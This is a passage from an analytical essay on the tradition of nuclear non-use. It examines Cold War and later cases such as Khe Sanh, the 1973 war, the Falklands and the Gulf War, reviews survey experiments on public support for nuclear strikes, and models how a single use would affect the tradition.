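These arguments may not have been what motivated the authors. People who find nuclear use repugnant may still argue from national interest when writing for the Pentagon, because such arguments are more likely to persuade it. In 2003 one of the four, Steven Weinberg, described a taboo that had developed since Hiroshima against using nuclear weapons for anything but deterrence, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. His remarks don't establish what motivated him in 1966, but they are a reason to be careful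 about inferring motives from official papers.

### Khe Sanh and Nixon's threats

The scientists' paper and an earlier CIA memorandum seem to have done little to discourage the military. *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Milonopoulos, 2018) traces what happened from declassified cables. In January 1968 North Vietnamese forces gathered around Khe Sanh, an American base near the border with the North, and Johnson feared another Dien Bien Phu. On 1 February General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked his commanders whether the area had suitable nuclear targets and what the main arguments were for and against using nuclear weapons. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, answered that a planning group in Okinawa was already well advanced. Its project was code-named Fracture Jaw.

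Neither man thought nuclear use likely. The next day Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told the president that the administration should do everything possible to prevent a crisis in which the generals would ask for nuclear weapons, and Johnson telephoned Wheeler that evening. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, then reported that he did not expect to need them. If the situation changed dramatically, though, he would consider using either nuclear weapons or chemical agents, which he evidently saw as the next step up in firepower.

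The planners carried on for another week. Then Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was challenging Johnson for the Democratic nomination, said in an interview that he knew of demands for nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Johnson was furious to learn how far the planning had gone, and on 12 February Sharp ordered Westmoreland to stop. The base at Khe Sanh held out with conventional bombing, so nobody asked the president whether to use nuclear weapons.

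Milonopoulos regards the episode as something of a success for the nuclear taboo, since Johnson consistently wanted to avoid being asked. But other writers attribute his reluctance to fear of escalation. Task & Purpose, a military news site, cites the *New York Times* as reporting that he feared "a wider war". The National Interest's *The U.S. Military Looked at Using Nuclear or Chemical Weapons During the Vietnam War* cites the historian Michael Beschloss as saying that Johnson did not think holding Khe Sanh was worth the risk of fighting China. Dean Rusk, by then Secretary of State, later emphasised that fallout could drift to Japan, the Philippines, China and the Soviet Union. None of the cables and memoranda that Milonopoulos quotes mentions precedent, although Johnson had appealed to it in public less than four years before.

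Tannenwald (2009), in *Nuclear weapons and the Vietnam War*, treats the war as one of the strongest tests of a taboo, because the United States accepted a humiliating defeat by a small non-nuclear state. If Dyson and colleagues were right, battlefield nuclear weapons would not have prevented that defeat, so the United States gave up little by not using them. Her argument is stronger for attacks on North Vietnam's cities and economy, which the scientists did not study, because the United States could have destroyed the country and chose not to.

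Richard Nixon believed that Eisenhower had used a nuclear threat successfully in Korea, but according to Bundy's history, which Paul cites, Nixon found that he could not make the same threat over Vietnam. In the autumn of 1969, his first year as president, the staff of his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, planned a short, heavy attack on North Vietnam and asked whether the United States should be prepared to use nuclear weapons. Nixon dropped the plan. He wrote in his memoirs that he had rejected a nuclear attack because the uproar at home and abroad would have given his administration the worst possible start.

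Nixon did try a quieter threat in October 1969, when he put American nuclear forces on alert and sent B-52 bombers towards the Soviet Union. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, reported that Nixon could not control himself even in conversation with a foreign diplomat. Nixon hid the alert from the American public so he could try to frighten Moscow without provoking the outcry that had met Truman's remarks in 1950. The war continued anyway. When Nixon explained why he had held back, he cited the immediate damage to his reputation as a new president and did not mention what other nuclear states might do later.

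### Israel in 1973 and Britain in 1982

Schelling wondered whether Israel would have resisted using nuclear weapons on Egyptian troops at the Suez Canal in 1973 if Nixon had used them in Vietnam a few years earlier. He assumed that Israeli leaders had the record of non-use in mind, or at least benefited from it without noticing. No published Israeli document shows that they did.

Israel probably had the means to use nuclear weapons in the 1973 war. Paul repeats a report that it had low-yield nuclear weapons for artillery with a range of 25 to 45 miles. *Taboo or tradition?* cites a 2003 newspaper article in which the historian Avner Cohen wrote that, on the second day of the war, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Cohen's informant, an aide to one of the ministers present, had waited outside the room, so his account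 is second-hand, and it came decades later.

Meir had several other reasons to refuse. Israel had never admitted having nuclear weapons, it needed American arms to continue the war, and its army recovered within days. Any one of these might have been enough, and together they explain her refusal with little need to assume that she worried about precedent.

The British case is even weaker evidence. Paul, writing in 1995, collected press reports that the fleet had taken nuclear depth charges to the South Atlantic and that a submarine with Polaris missiles had followed. The Ministry of Defence confirmed in 2003 that some ships had carried nuclear depth charges, but said Britain had never intended to use them. Paul cites the political scientist George Quester, who thought the navy had the weapons aboard because it was following standard procedures and lacked time to unload them.

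Britain was also fighting to recover islands where about 1,800 British subjects lived. A nuclear attack on the Argentine garrison would have killed the people the fleet had come to free. Ships at sea and airfields on the mainland were possible targets, but the British could win with conventional weapons. Margaret Thatcher might have been seriously tempted to use nuclear weapons if Argentina had sunk an aircraft carrier. Schelling included her among the leaders who might have acted differently if nuclear weapons had been used in Vietnam.

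### Silence over Afghanistan

The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989 and left without winning. Schelling recalled never having read or heard any public discussion of whether it might use nuclear weapons there. He believed the inhibition was so widely shared that their use "wouldn't even have been thought of", and he suggested that the long record of non-use was part of the reason.

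This is a large conclusion to draw from silence. The Soviet government did not debate its military options in public, and an American economist would not have heard its leaders' private discussions. No record of them discussing nuclear use has come to light since, which gives his conclusion some support. If Soviet leaders never considered it, the case fits the taboo better than a self-interested tradition, because leaders have to consider an act before they can weigh its harm to their reputation.

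Soviet leaders may also have had no worthwhile nuclear option to consider in Afghanistan. Afghan guerrillas, like the Vietnamese, moved in small groups and were hard to find. The Soviet Union was defending a friendly government in Kabul, and Afghanistan bordered Soviet territory, so fallout could have reached Soviet citizens. Paul adds that nuclear use might have upset the balance with the United States. Defeat was embarrassing but did not threaten the Soviet state.

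Soviet military spending in the 1960s is better evidence of restraint. Moscow officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs there. Schelling pointed out that this capability would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. He concluded that Soviet leaders tacitly accepted the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons that their doctrine denied. NATO was making a similar investment, and Schelling called the two efforts unacknowledged arms control. But fear of retaliation could also explain the Soviet investment, since NATO, unlike the Afghans, had nuclear weapons.

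In 1982, in the third year of its war in Afghanistan, the Soviet Union promised not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise is easy to make, and this one was aimed mainly at Western opinion. But it would have made a nuclear attack in Afghanistan more damaging to Soviet prestige, so a government seriously considering such an attack would have had little reason to make the promise.

### What if Iraq had used chemical weapons in 1991?

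Schelling thought the United States was "spared from temptation" in the Gulf War. Iraq had chemical weapons and had used them before. If it had killed large numbers of American troops with them, the president might have felt obliged to go beyond conventional weapons. Schelling was confident that the armed forces would then have chosen battlefield nuclear weapons over gas. They had trained with nuclear weapons and understood how they behaved in different weather and terrain, while soldiers traditionally despised poison. A nuclear response would have ended the 45-year record of non-use.

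He claimed only that the temptation would have been strong and that any president would have recognised how grave the decision was, not that the president would have agreed. On this view, the record of non-use survived partly because Saddam Hussein did not test it.

American officials' memoirs suggest that the danger was smaller. James Baker, then Secretary of State, wrote that President George H. W. Bush had decided before the war not to answer a chemical attack with nuclear or chemical weapons. In public, Bush kept his threat vague, warning Iraq of the strongest possible response. He might still have reversed a decision made in December if thousands of soldiers had died in February. Paul found no compelling evidence that the administration seriously considered a nuclear attack, though he noted reports that it might retaliate with nuclear weapons if Iraq made massive use of chemical or biological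 ones.

Colin Powell, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, came closest to arguing from precedent. He recalled that when Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, asked about nuclear options, he told Cheney that they were not going to "let that genie loose". Powell had the options studied anyway and found that seriously damaging one Iraqi division spread out in the desert would take a considerable number of small weapons. This casts some doubt on Tannenwald's judgement that a small warhead would have been militarily useful there. Powell's metaphor implies that a single use would be hard to reverse, as Schelling feared. But he published this account four years later, and he also had a military reason for restraint.

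### Why Egypt and Argentina attacked

The record of non-use could also have influenced the nuclear powers' opponents. Paul thought that Egypt and Argentina counted on restraint, but much of his evidence points to a simpler explanation.

Egypt planned a war of about three weeks, within 20 miles of the canal. Sadat expected the war to draw in the superpowers and lead to American pressure that would force Israel to negotiate. He had been in contact with Kissinger beforehand, and Paul thinks Sadat may have wanted Israel to learn through Washington that his aims were limited. All of this made an Israeli nuclear attack implausible, whether or not Sadat believed in a tradition of non-use.

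Military weakness, as well as the nuclear danger, limited Egypt's attack. General Saad el-Shazly, Egypt's chief of staff, wrote that Egypt was too weak to drive Israel out of Sinai and that a limited attack was all its capabilities "would permit". Egypt would probably have made much the same plan if Israel had had no nuclear weapons.

Some senior Egyptians did not rely on Israeli restraint. In the early 1970s a group that included the editor Mohamed Heikal and the diplomat Ismail Fahmi wanted the Soviet Union to station nuclear weapons in Egypt, or at least to guarantee protection against Israel's. Sadat feared the political consequences, and Moscow refused. If Egypt's leaders had generally trusted the tradition of non-use, they would have had less reason to argue about this. Paul's study also leaves out Syria's calculations, which would have been a harder test because Syria attacked on the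 Golan Heights, much closer to Israel's towns than Sinai was.

Argentina's leaders hardly expected to fight. Before the invasion the foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, asked his missions in London and New York how Britain would react. They advised that it would probably break off relations and impose sanctions but not take military action. Britain seemed to confirm this by deciding to withdraw the patrol ship HMS *Endurance* from the South Atlantic, and it gave no strong warning until 31 March 1982, two days before the landing. The junta aimed to occupy the islands and then negotiate. Argentine planners thought that if Britain did fight, 5,000 men in defensive positions could hold off a force three times as large.

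According to Paul, the junta remained confident that Britain would not use nuclear weapons even when the British fleet sailed amid reports that it had some on board. His evidence for this is mainly an interview with two Argentines. One of them, Carlos Büsser, commanded the landing but was not a member of the junta. The islands were far from Britain and had little economic or strategic value, which was reason enough to discount a nuclear reply. Paul's conclusion that the taboo played "a major role" in the junta's thinking is stronger than this evidence allows.

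Avey's *Tempting Fate* (2019) offers a general version of the simpler explanation. He counts sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen between non-nuclear states, so nuclear states have not been immune from attack. He argues that a non-nuclear state works out what might provoke a nuclear strike and stops short of it, betting that a strike would then do its opponent more harm than good.

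The consequences Avey has in mind, such as a diplomatic backlash and proliferation, are largely the ones in Paul's theory. Avey therefore leaves room for self-deterrence, but makes it depend on how much danger the attacker poses. Surprisingly, he predicts that a weak non-nuclear state can fight a nuclear opponent more freely than a strong one can, because a strong state poses more danger and must limit itself more carefully to avoid a nuclear strike. He expects the nuclear side to have a large conventional advantage in most of these wars, and he does not expect it to face a serious threat to its territory or government.

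If Avey is right, the weaker states deserve some credit for the unbroken record of non-use, because they kept the stakes low enough for their opponents to accept a stalemate or defeat. Even when Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991, it used conventional warheads, although it had chemical weapons. Paul inferred from the attacks that Iraq was fairly confident Israel would not use nuclear weapons. But Saddam's choice of warhead suggests he was not confident enough to test whether Israel would also hold back after a chemical attack.

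## Do people reject nuclear use because of the precedent it would set?

Few of the officials who considered using nuclear weapons wrote that they feared setting a precedent, but Americans who reject nuclear use in surveys seem to fear that more than anything else. These surveys are experiments in which researchers write several versions of a story about a war, give each version to a randomly chosen group, and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, a large gap between their answers almost certainly comes from the difference between the stories.

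Survey experiments can describe situations in which using a nuclear weapon would be tempting. Such situations have been rare, and American commanders in Korea and Vietnam had trouble finding targets worth a nuclear weapon. A researcher can stipulate that the weapon will work and that the enemy has none, although the respondents will never have to give the order.

### A strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory

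In their 2013 experiment, Press and colleagues gave Americans a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building an atomic bomb in a Syrian laboratory. The United States could attack it with nuclear or conventional weapons, and the researchers varied how much more effective the nuclear weapon would be. This separates opponents who think nuclear use is wrong in itself from those who weigh consequences, because only the second group has a reason to accept nuclear use when the weapon is more effective.

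Public support for using nuclear weapons rose dramatically when the weapons had an advantage over conventional ones. Press and colleagues concluded that military usefulness largely drove opinion, and that the public's aversion showed few signs of being a taboo. This is strong evidence against a strict taboo but weaker evidence against a looser moral view, since someone may think nuclear use is gravely wrong and still prefer it to letting terrorists destroy a city.

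Another version presented the attack as already over. Schwartz (2024) adapted it in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* and quotes the headline of the mock news article, in which the Red Cross estimated that the American strike had killed 1,000 people. Respondents then rated their approval of the operation on a six-point scale.

The American respondents who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because it might set a precedent, leading other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This is the self-interested form of Schelling's argument. It explains only the opponents' views, since people who were willing to use the weapon had either not thought of the precedent or not been concerned enough about it to oppose nuclear use.

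Sagan and Valentino, two of the three researchers, tested a harder case in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). As Schwartz describes the scenario, the United States is at war with Iran and has destroyed its nuclear facilities and air force, but Iran will not surrender unconditionally. The president can continue a costly ground war or force a surrender by dropping a nuclear weapon on a city, which would kill 100,000 civilians. Across the two studies, most Americans approved of a nuclear strike if it offered a military advantage or saved American soldiers. According to Schwartz, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) found largely the same pattern in Britain, France and Israel, so the American results don't simply reflect an unusually warlike public.

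### Does the precedent argument survive a reply?

Most persuasion experiments show people a single, unanswered message, but a citizen in a real crisis would hear politicians and commentators arguing on both sides. *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (Sagan and Valentino, 2025) paired messages against nuclear use with messages in favour. The messages covered whether nuclear use would be legal, how well the weapons would work, and whether using them would set a precedent for others.

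The researchers expected a message to reduce support for nuclear use if it told people something they had not already considered, concerned something they cared about, and kept its effect after they had read a strong reply. Most messages had modest effects that counter-arguments largely reversed. The warning about precedent, that American use might make the country's adversaries more likely to use nuclear weapons later, reduced support the most. In *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account by CISAC, the Stanford centre that Sagan co-directs, Valentino says that this message "stuck" even when people had read the other side. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

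The 2025 result is better evidence than the 2013 finding about opponents' reasons. People often misjudge why they hold an opinion, but the 2025 result doesn't depend on their judgement, because the researchers changed what people read and measured how their support changed. The precedent warning worked better than the other messages, but those were weak, and the result falls far short of showing that the warning could turn a country against a strike its president wants.

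The two findings are also in some tension. If a message works only when it tells people something new, then the warning about precedent worked because many respondents had not considered it, yet the opponents in 2013 already had it in mind. The most likely explanation is that the two findings reflect different groups of people. Those who think of the precedent unprompted tend to oppose nuclear use from the start, and the warning persuades some of the rest. In that case, fear of precedent is a common reason for opposing nuclear use, but supporters rarely think of it. A government planning a strike could then expect many voters not to consider the precedent unless somebody brought it up.

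The condition of novelty also affects how to interpret the weak effect of the moral messages. Nearly everyone already knows that a nuclear weapon kills civilians horribly, and people may have taken this into account before the experiment. Telling them again would then have little effect, even if moral feeling was greatly reducing their support. The experiment measures how much further an argument can move people, so the argument that has already moved them most may show only a small effect.

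For Paul's reputation arbiters, the scientists, strategists and campaigners who teach the world to condemn nuclear use, it is fairly clear that arguing about what other states will do next should achieve more than appealing to law or conscience, at least with the American public. The study leaves open which argument would work better in other countries, and whether political leaders would strengthen or weaken the message by taking a side. Johnson himself made the argument from the record of non-use in 1964, when he had no wish to use the weapons, but a president who wanted to use them would argue against it.

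### Stronger moral and legal constraints

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, took a more hopeful view, which Schwartz reports but disagrees with. Using a similar scenario, they found that support for nuclear use fell when they first drew people's attention to ethical norms. Schwartz also expects details about international law to lower support. Other researchers reduced support by vividly describing what a nuclear attack does to civilians, or by mentioning casualties and environmental damage. None of these studies found anything like an absolute prohibition.

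Part of the disagreement with Sagan and Valentino may come from whether respondents also read a counterargument. A person who has just thought about the laws of war will probably judge a strike more harshly than one who has also read the case for ignoring them. The prompts may also have different effects. Reminding people of a rule they already accept can make them apply it without teaching them anything new, so even a strong moral belief could need a prompt. Leaders would get such prompts from lawyers, allies and churches in any slow crisis, but perhaps from nobody in a fast one.

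Carpenter and Montgomery also objected to the scenarios, which they called "fairly unrealistic" hard cases for a norm. The Iran story gave respondents only two options, a nuclear attack or a costly ground war. Schwartz repeated it in 2021 with about 900 Americans and added a third option, bringing all the troops home before Iran surrendered. The result supports the objection. Although 53.7 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike, only 40.1 per cent preferred the strike to continuing the ground war, and only about a third preferred it to withdrawal.

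Many people would therefore approve of a nuclear attack they would not have chosen. Schwartz thinks approval is the more useful measure, because a leader cares less about what voters would have preferred than about whether they will support him afterwards. That is reasonable if the question is whether the public would restrain a determined president. But preference is a better measure of whether people reject nuclear use, and most Americans preferred not to use nuclear weapons even in a scenario designed to make their use tempting.

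Schwartz answers the complaint that the scenarios are unrealistic by arguing that anyone can keep a rule when breaking it offers no benefit. He compares the nuclear norm to the norm against torture, which Americans supported until the attacks of September 2001 gave them a reason to abandon it. His point is sound but incomplete, because the scenarios also remove the doubts about military results that troubled real officials such as General Collins.

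Moral feeling doesn't always favour restraint. Rathbun and Stein (2020), whom Schwartz cites, found that people who think it right to protect their own group and punish those who threaten it are more likely to support nuclear use. In Schwartz's first experiment, 89 per cent of those who judged a strike ethical approved of it, compared with 17 per cent of those who judged it unethical. Many supporters evidently believed the attack was ethical. Anyone who explains non-use by the public's morals therefore has to specify which morals they mean.

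### Would other countries' publics condemn the user?

Leaders have expected foreigners to react severely to nuclear use. Dulles, who had tried hard to get the weapons treated as ordinary, thought that using them in response to a new Soviet blockade of Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". General Ridgway feared that nuclear use would leave the United States "friendless and isolated". NSC 68, an American policy paper from 1950, predicted that a larger share of people abroad than at home would doubt the justice of a nuclear war, particularly in Western Europe.

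Schwartz tested this expectation by changing only the country that carries out the attack in the earlier experiments. He ran three surveys in the United States and one in India in 2021. In three of the four, the strike targeted an Islamic State laboratory making atomic weapons and unintentionally killed 1,000 civilians. The fourth used the Iran scenario. The table gives the percentage who approved of each strike. The percentages for Pakistan and Russia are calculated from the gaps he reports.

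| Scenario and respondents | Own government attacks | Ally or partner attacks | Another country attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike on laboratory, Americans (June) | United States 53.8 | France 54.3 | Pakistan about 44, Russia about 40 |
| Nuclear strike on Iranian city, Americans (July) | United States 53.7 | Israel 48.9 | |
| Nuclear strike on laboratory, Indians (September) | India 55.7 | United States 54.5 | Pakistan, significantly lower |
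| Nuclear strike on laboratory, Americans (December) | United States 62.9 | | Russia about 47 |
| Conventional strike on laboratory, Americans (December) | United States 72.8 | | Russia about 49 |

Americans approved of a French nuclear strike as readily as an American one, and Indians approved of an American strike almost as readily as an Indian one. Fewer respondents approved of a rival's strike, though around two in five still did. Schwartz concludes that a state that used nuclear weapons would not necessarily lose its allies, and that policymakers have overestimated how strongly others would react.

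The December survey comes closest to isolating the effect of using a nuclear weapon. Approval of an American strike was about ten points lower when the weapon was nuclear, compared with about two points lower for a Russian strike. Respondents disliked the Russian attack because it was Russian, and the choice of weapon made little difference. These results suggest that a government foreigners already distrust would lose little more esteem by using a nuclear weapon, which is close to what critics of the tradition have feared about isolated states.

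These estimates are imprecise, however. Each group in the first survey had only about 200 people, so a comparison between two groups has a margin of error of roughly ten points. Approval of the same American strike on the same laboratory was 53.8 per cent in June and 62.9 per cent in December. The survey could easily have missed a real difference of five points between a French strike and an American one. Schwartz's explanation is that people regard allies as members of their own group and see violence that protects the group as virtuous. But he acknowledges that, before seeing any results, he had predicted that people would judge an ally more harshly than their own government, so he fitted at least part of this explanation to the findings.

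A larger problem is that the scenario leaves out fear of Soviet bombs, the main reason European allies objected in the 1950s. An American judging a French attack on terrorists in Syria faces no such risk and benefits from the attack, since the laboratory threatened Americans too. The strike also succeeds, so Schwartz's respondents were in effect judging a quick victory after the fact. Bedell Smith told Eisenhower in 1953 that friends who had left would come back after such a victory. Schwartz expects approval to be lower if the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

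Some evidence supports him on this. According to his review of earlier work, Smetana and Onderco found that Russians were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one in a war with NATO in the Baltic states. Sukin found that most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had made nuclear threats. Fear of retaliation can explain both results, so we can learn little from them about a tradition that is supposed to protect the defenceless.

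Schwartz's samples are also poorly suited to testing Paul's argument. The United States is the state whose restraint depended most on its allies, yet only the Indian survey covered foreigners' views of an American strike, and India is a partner without a defence treaty. The surveys included no European ally or neutral country. Respondents also only gave opinions, and someone who mildly approves of a strike might still want their own country to stay out of it. Governments can also act on the anger of a large minority. A prime minister would face political pressure if 45 per cent of voters thought their country's protector had done something terrible.

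Schwartz also thinks that if officials learned that foreign publics were more forgiving than they had supposed, they might revise their expectations, which could make them more willing to use nuclear weapons. Or they might still expect a harsh reaction and be deterred by it, even if they were mistaken. The second possibility seems more likely for some time, since few heads of government would risk an alliance on the results of an online survey.

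### Do officials think like the public?

Officials have seldom taken part in these experiments, and the best evidence about how they think comes from Pauly's study of Cold War war games. In one game, Schwartz notes, the players cited "world revulsion toward the use of nuclear weapons". The public's typical worry, that someone will one day follow the precedent and use nuclear weapons against them, appears less often in the official record. Perhaps citizens see themselves as possible victims of a nuclear attack, while officials expect to have to explain one to allies.

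Interview evidence also supports this. Debak Das, whose work Schwartz cites, found that Indian policymakers were highly concerned about international reactions during the 1999 Kargil War against Pakistan. Pakistan also had nuclear weapons, which gave India another reason for caution.

Schwartz defends surveys of the public partly by citing Joshua Kertzer's analysis of 162 experiments run on both officials and citizens. In more than 98 per cent of the comparisons, the same change to a scenario moved both groups' answers in the same direction. This suggests that a warning about precedent would also reduce officials' support for nuclear use, but it is weak evidence of their initial level of support. If 50 per cent of citizens and 10 per cent of officials favoured a strike, and a warning lowered both figures, Kertzer would count the two groups as agreeing.

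Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the starting points of elites and the public do differ, because most people don't think or know much about nuclear weapons and their opinions are therefore easy to change. He calls public support for nuclear use "alarmingly high and malleable" and infers that non-use may depend on the restraint of elites. His explanation also suggests that the precedent argument would have less effect on officials than on the public. The planners of April 1953, for example, had already listed precedent as a disadvantage, so a message about it would have told them nothing new.

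Public opinion could still matter to officials who have made up their own minds. According to Schwartz, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) found that members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use military force when they learned that citizens supported it, because they feared the political consequences of defying them. *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on government employees in Britain and the United States. Public support significantly increased their willingness to endorse nuclear first use against a non-nuclear adversary, and it also affected whether they believed national leaders would give the order.

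Together with Sagan and Valentino's result, this suggests that the precedent argument might restrain even a government that does not find it persuasive, by lowering public support for nuclear use and so making officials more reluctant. But public opinion could also make officials more willing to use nuclear weapons, if voters were enraged by an attack on their own troops. Both effects are modest compared with that of the military situation, and Truman, for example, did not consult a poll before refusing to bomb the Yalu dam.

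### Stated reasons and real ones

The reasons people give for opposing a nuclear strike may be afterthoughts. Schwartz admits that he cannot tell whether people oppose a strike because they judge it immoral, or call it immoral to justify opposing it. The same doubt applies to the 2013 opponents who said they feared setting a precedent. Some may simply find nuclear weapons repellent and cite precedent because it sounds like a hard-headed answer to a military question. Scientists writing for the Pentagon might do the same.

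Outright dishonesty seems to be a smaller problem. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022) looked for people who hide their true opinions in anonymous surveys for fear of disapproval, and found them when asking about chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. Some Americans apparently feel they should hide support for using poison gas but not for using a nuclear weapon, which is odd if nuclear use is taboo.

Average responses are also a poor guide to what the single person who would decide will do. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports online experiments, begun in 2019, that used variations of the Iran scenario and examined differences by political identity, sex and how punitive people are. It concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war, and that their choices depend heavily on context, how they think and personal quirks. It warns against assuming that leaders will be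 predictable in a limited war or will avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis. A tradition kept out of self-interest needs each successive leader to see roughly the same interest, but respondents given the same facts did not see the same interest.

Goddard and Larkin complain that this research has innovated more in method than in theory, and the ambiguity of *precedent* supports this. Some people may fear a precedent out of self-interest, because they expect the next weapon to fall on Chicago. Others may object on principle, since "what if everyone did this?" is also an old way of saying that an act is wrong. Both groups would choose the same answer in a survey, and both would respond to a message about attacks on America and its allies.

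The moral and self-interested explanations predict different reactions when the later victim is a country in which Americans have no stake. An experiment could tell one group that American nuclear use would probably lead to a nuclear attack on the United States, and another that it would probably lead to one in a distant war between two states with no American ties. If the second warning reduced support for nuclear use nearly as much as the first, the public's fear of precedent would be largely a moral belief. If it had almost no effect, advocates of the self-interested account would have direct evidence for what they now have to infer.

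## Does the tradition grow stronger the longer it lasts?

The "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use were only one of President Johnson's reasons for restraint. In *Remarks in Cadillac Square, Detroit*, Johnson (1964) first told a Labor Day crowd that a nuclear exchange would kill 100 million Americans and more than 100 million Russians. Right after the sentences that Schelling quotes, he warned of "an uncertain path of blows and counterblows whose outcome none may know". He said more about the fear of Soviet retaliation than about the record of non-use.

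Schelling cared most about the record of non-use, which he saw as an accumulated investment. By 2005 it was sixty years old, and he judged that nuclear weapons were under a much heavier curse than the one Dulles had complained of. If he was right, and if Paul is right that each act of self-deterrence adds to the tradition, then restraint perpetuates itself. In that case the record, now more than eighty years long, should be much harder to break than it was in Johnson's time.

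But an investment is worth only what it will bring in. A company that has spent nineteen years digging a canal has no reason to finish it if no ships will come. Likewise, a long record of restraint gives a leader a self-interested reason to continue only if the record's length affects what others would do or think after somebody broke it.

Time might also strengthen the moral feeling against the weapons, whatever governments do. Schelling quotes the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who saw a "gradual sanctification" of the bombing in the demonstrations and press coverage of Hiroshima's fortieth anniversary, and compared the anniversary to a religious holiday. Weinberg admitted he could not prove it. The feeling could also fade as the last people who remember 1945 die. Schelling thought it a crucial question whether people outside Western culture shared it.

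### What one use does to a long record

To illustrate the effect on expectations with invented numbers, suppose foreign governments begin as if they had watched ten states that were tempted to use a nuclear weapon, nine of which refrained. They therefore put the probability that the next tempted state will refrain at 0.9. If the next n cases all end in restraint, the record becomes 9 + n restraints in 10 + n cases.

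If another state is now tempted to use the weapon, expected restraint becomes (10 + n)/(11 + n) if it refrains and (9 + n)/(11 + n) if it doesn't. Using the weapon instead of refraining therefore lowers expected restraint by 1/(11 + n), which shrinks as n grows. In the same way, a bad result lowers a student's average less after forty tests than after ten.

Instead of averaging, other observers might think that a rule has ended once somebody breaks it. After a violation, they would expect restraint with a probability of only 0.80, however long the rule had lasted.

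| Further restraints seen (n) | Expected restraint after one more refusal | Loss from one use, if observers count cases | Loss from one use, if any use resets expectations to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.152 |
| 30 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0.176 |

If observers only count cases, a longer record makes a breach matter less. A longer record strengthens restraint only if observers treat it as all-or-nothing, and even then the gain levels off. The first ten additional cases add about 0.04 to the loss of expected restraint after a breach, and the next twenty add about 0.02. Expected restraint cannot rise above 1, so the loss cannot exceed 0.20.

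The difference is large enough to reverse a decision. In the earlier model, a patient government stood to gain 60 by using a nuclear weapon and to lose 110, made up of an immediate 20 in reputation and 90 from a yearly loss of 10. Here the yearly loss starts at 10 when n is 0 and changes in proportion to the damage to expectations. If observers count cases, the total loss falls from 110 to 67 after ten further cases and to 44 after thirty. That is below the gain of 60, so a government that once refrained would now use the weapon. If any use resets expectations, the total loss rises to 146 after ten further cases and to 165 after thirty.

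The immediate damage to reputation may also grow as the record lengthens, because a leader who ended eighty years of restraint would be more notorious than one who ended five years of it. In the example, this damage would have to rise from 20 to about 36 over thirty cases to keep the case-counters' government from using the weapon, and nobody knows whether it grows that fast.

Johnson counted years, but observers learn most from occasions when a government had something to gain from using nuclear weapons, and there have been few of these. Paul counted ten wars up to 1991, and in some of them, such as the Soviet war in Afghanistan, no record shows that anyone proposed a nuclear attack. Eighty years of non-use may include only about ten such occasions.

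The history of poison gas offers some evidence of how governments react when somebody breaks a rule. Armies used gas widely in the First World War, and Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, yet Germany and its Western enemies did not use it against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War. Restraint can evidently form again after a breach, although both sides also had gas and feared retaliation.

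Nuclear testing is a closer parallel. The largest nuclear powers stopped explosive tests in the 1990s. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but none of the largest powers openly resumed testing. They did not treat these tests as a sign of what their main rivals would do. By analogy, a North Korean nuclear attack might change Washington's expectations of Moscow much less than a Russian attack would.

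Whether a nuclear attack ended the tradition would also depend partly on how other governments responded. If they retaliated with nuclear weapons, they might restore deterrence, but this would be another use and would confirm that the weapons have a place in war. If they punished the attacker through diplomatic, economic and conventional military means, they would be treating the attack as a violation of a rule that still stood.

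### Wider doctrines

No state has broken the tradition since the Cold War, so evidence that it is weakening has to come from what governments say, what they threaten and which other limits they abandon. Paul worried about their declared policies, and *Taboo or tradition?* cites American strategy papers of September and December 2002, written after the attacks on New York and Washington, along with studies and press reports on the other nuclear powers. In 1993, Russia had already dropped the Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that allows it to use nuclear weapons first in some circumstances, such as when it judges that an attack on its leadership is imminent.

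Some changes have narrowed the conditions for use. In 2010 the Obama administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states in good standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even if they attacked with chemical or biological weapons.

Governments write doctrines partly to frighten opponents, so a wider doctrine is weak evidence that use is near. Eisenhower's 1953 policy, that nuclear weapons were as available as other munitions, was wider than any of these later statements, and he never used them. Wider doctrines mainly weaken the idea that the rule has no exceptions. A government that has listed exceptions in advance can claim that its attack was one of them, and if others accept the claim, it will lose less by attacking.

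### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s and belongs to no alliance that would defend it with nuclear weapons. When its army drove Russian forces back in the autumn of 2022, a nuclear state was losing ground to a non-nuclear one, as the United States had in Korea in the winter of 1950. That September President Putin said he would use every available means to protect Russian territory and that he was not bluffing.

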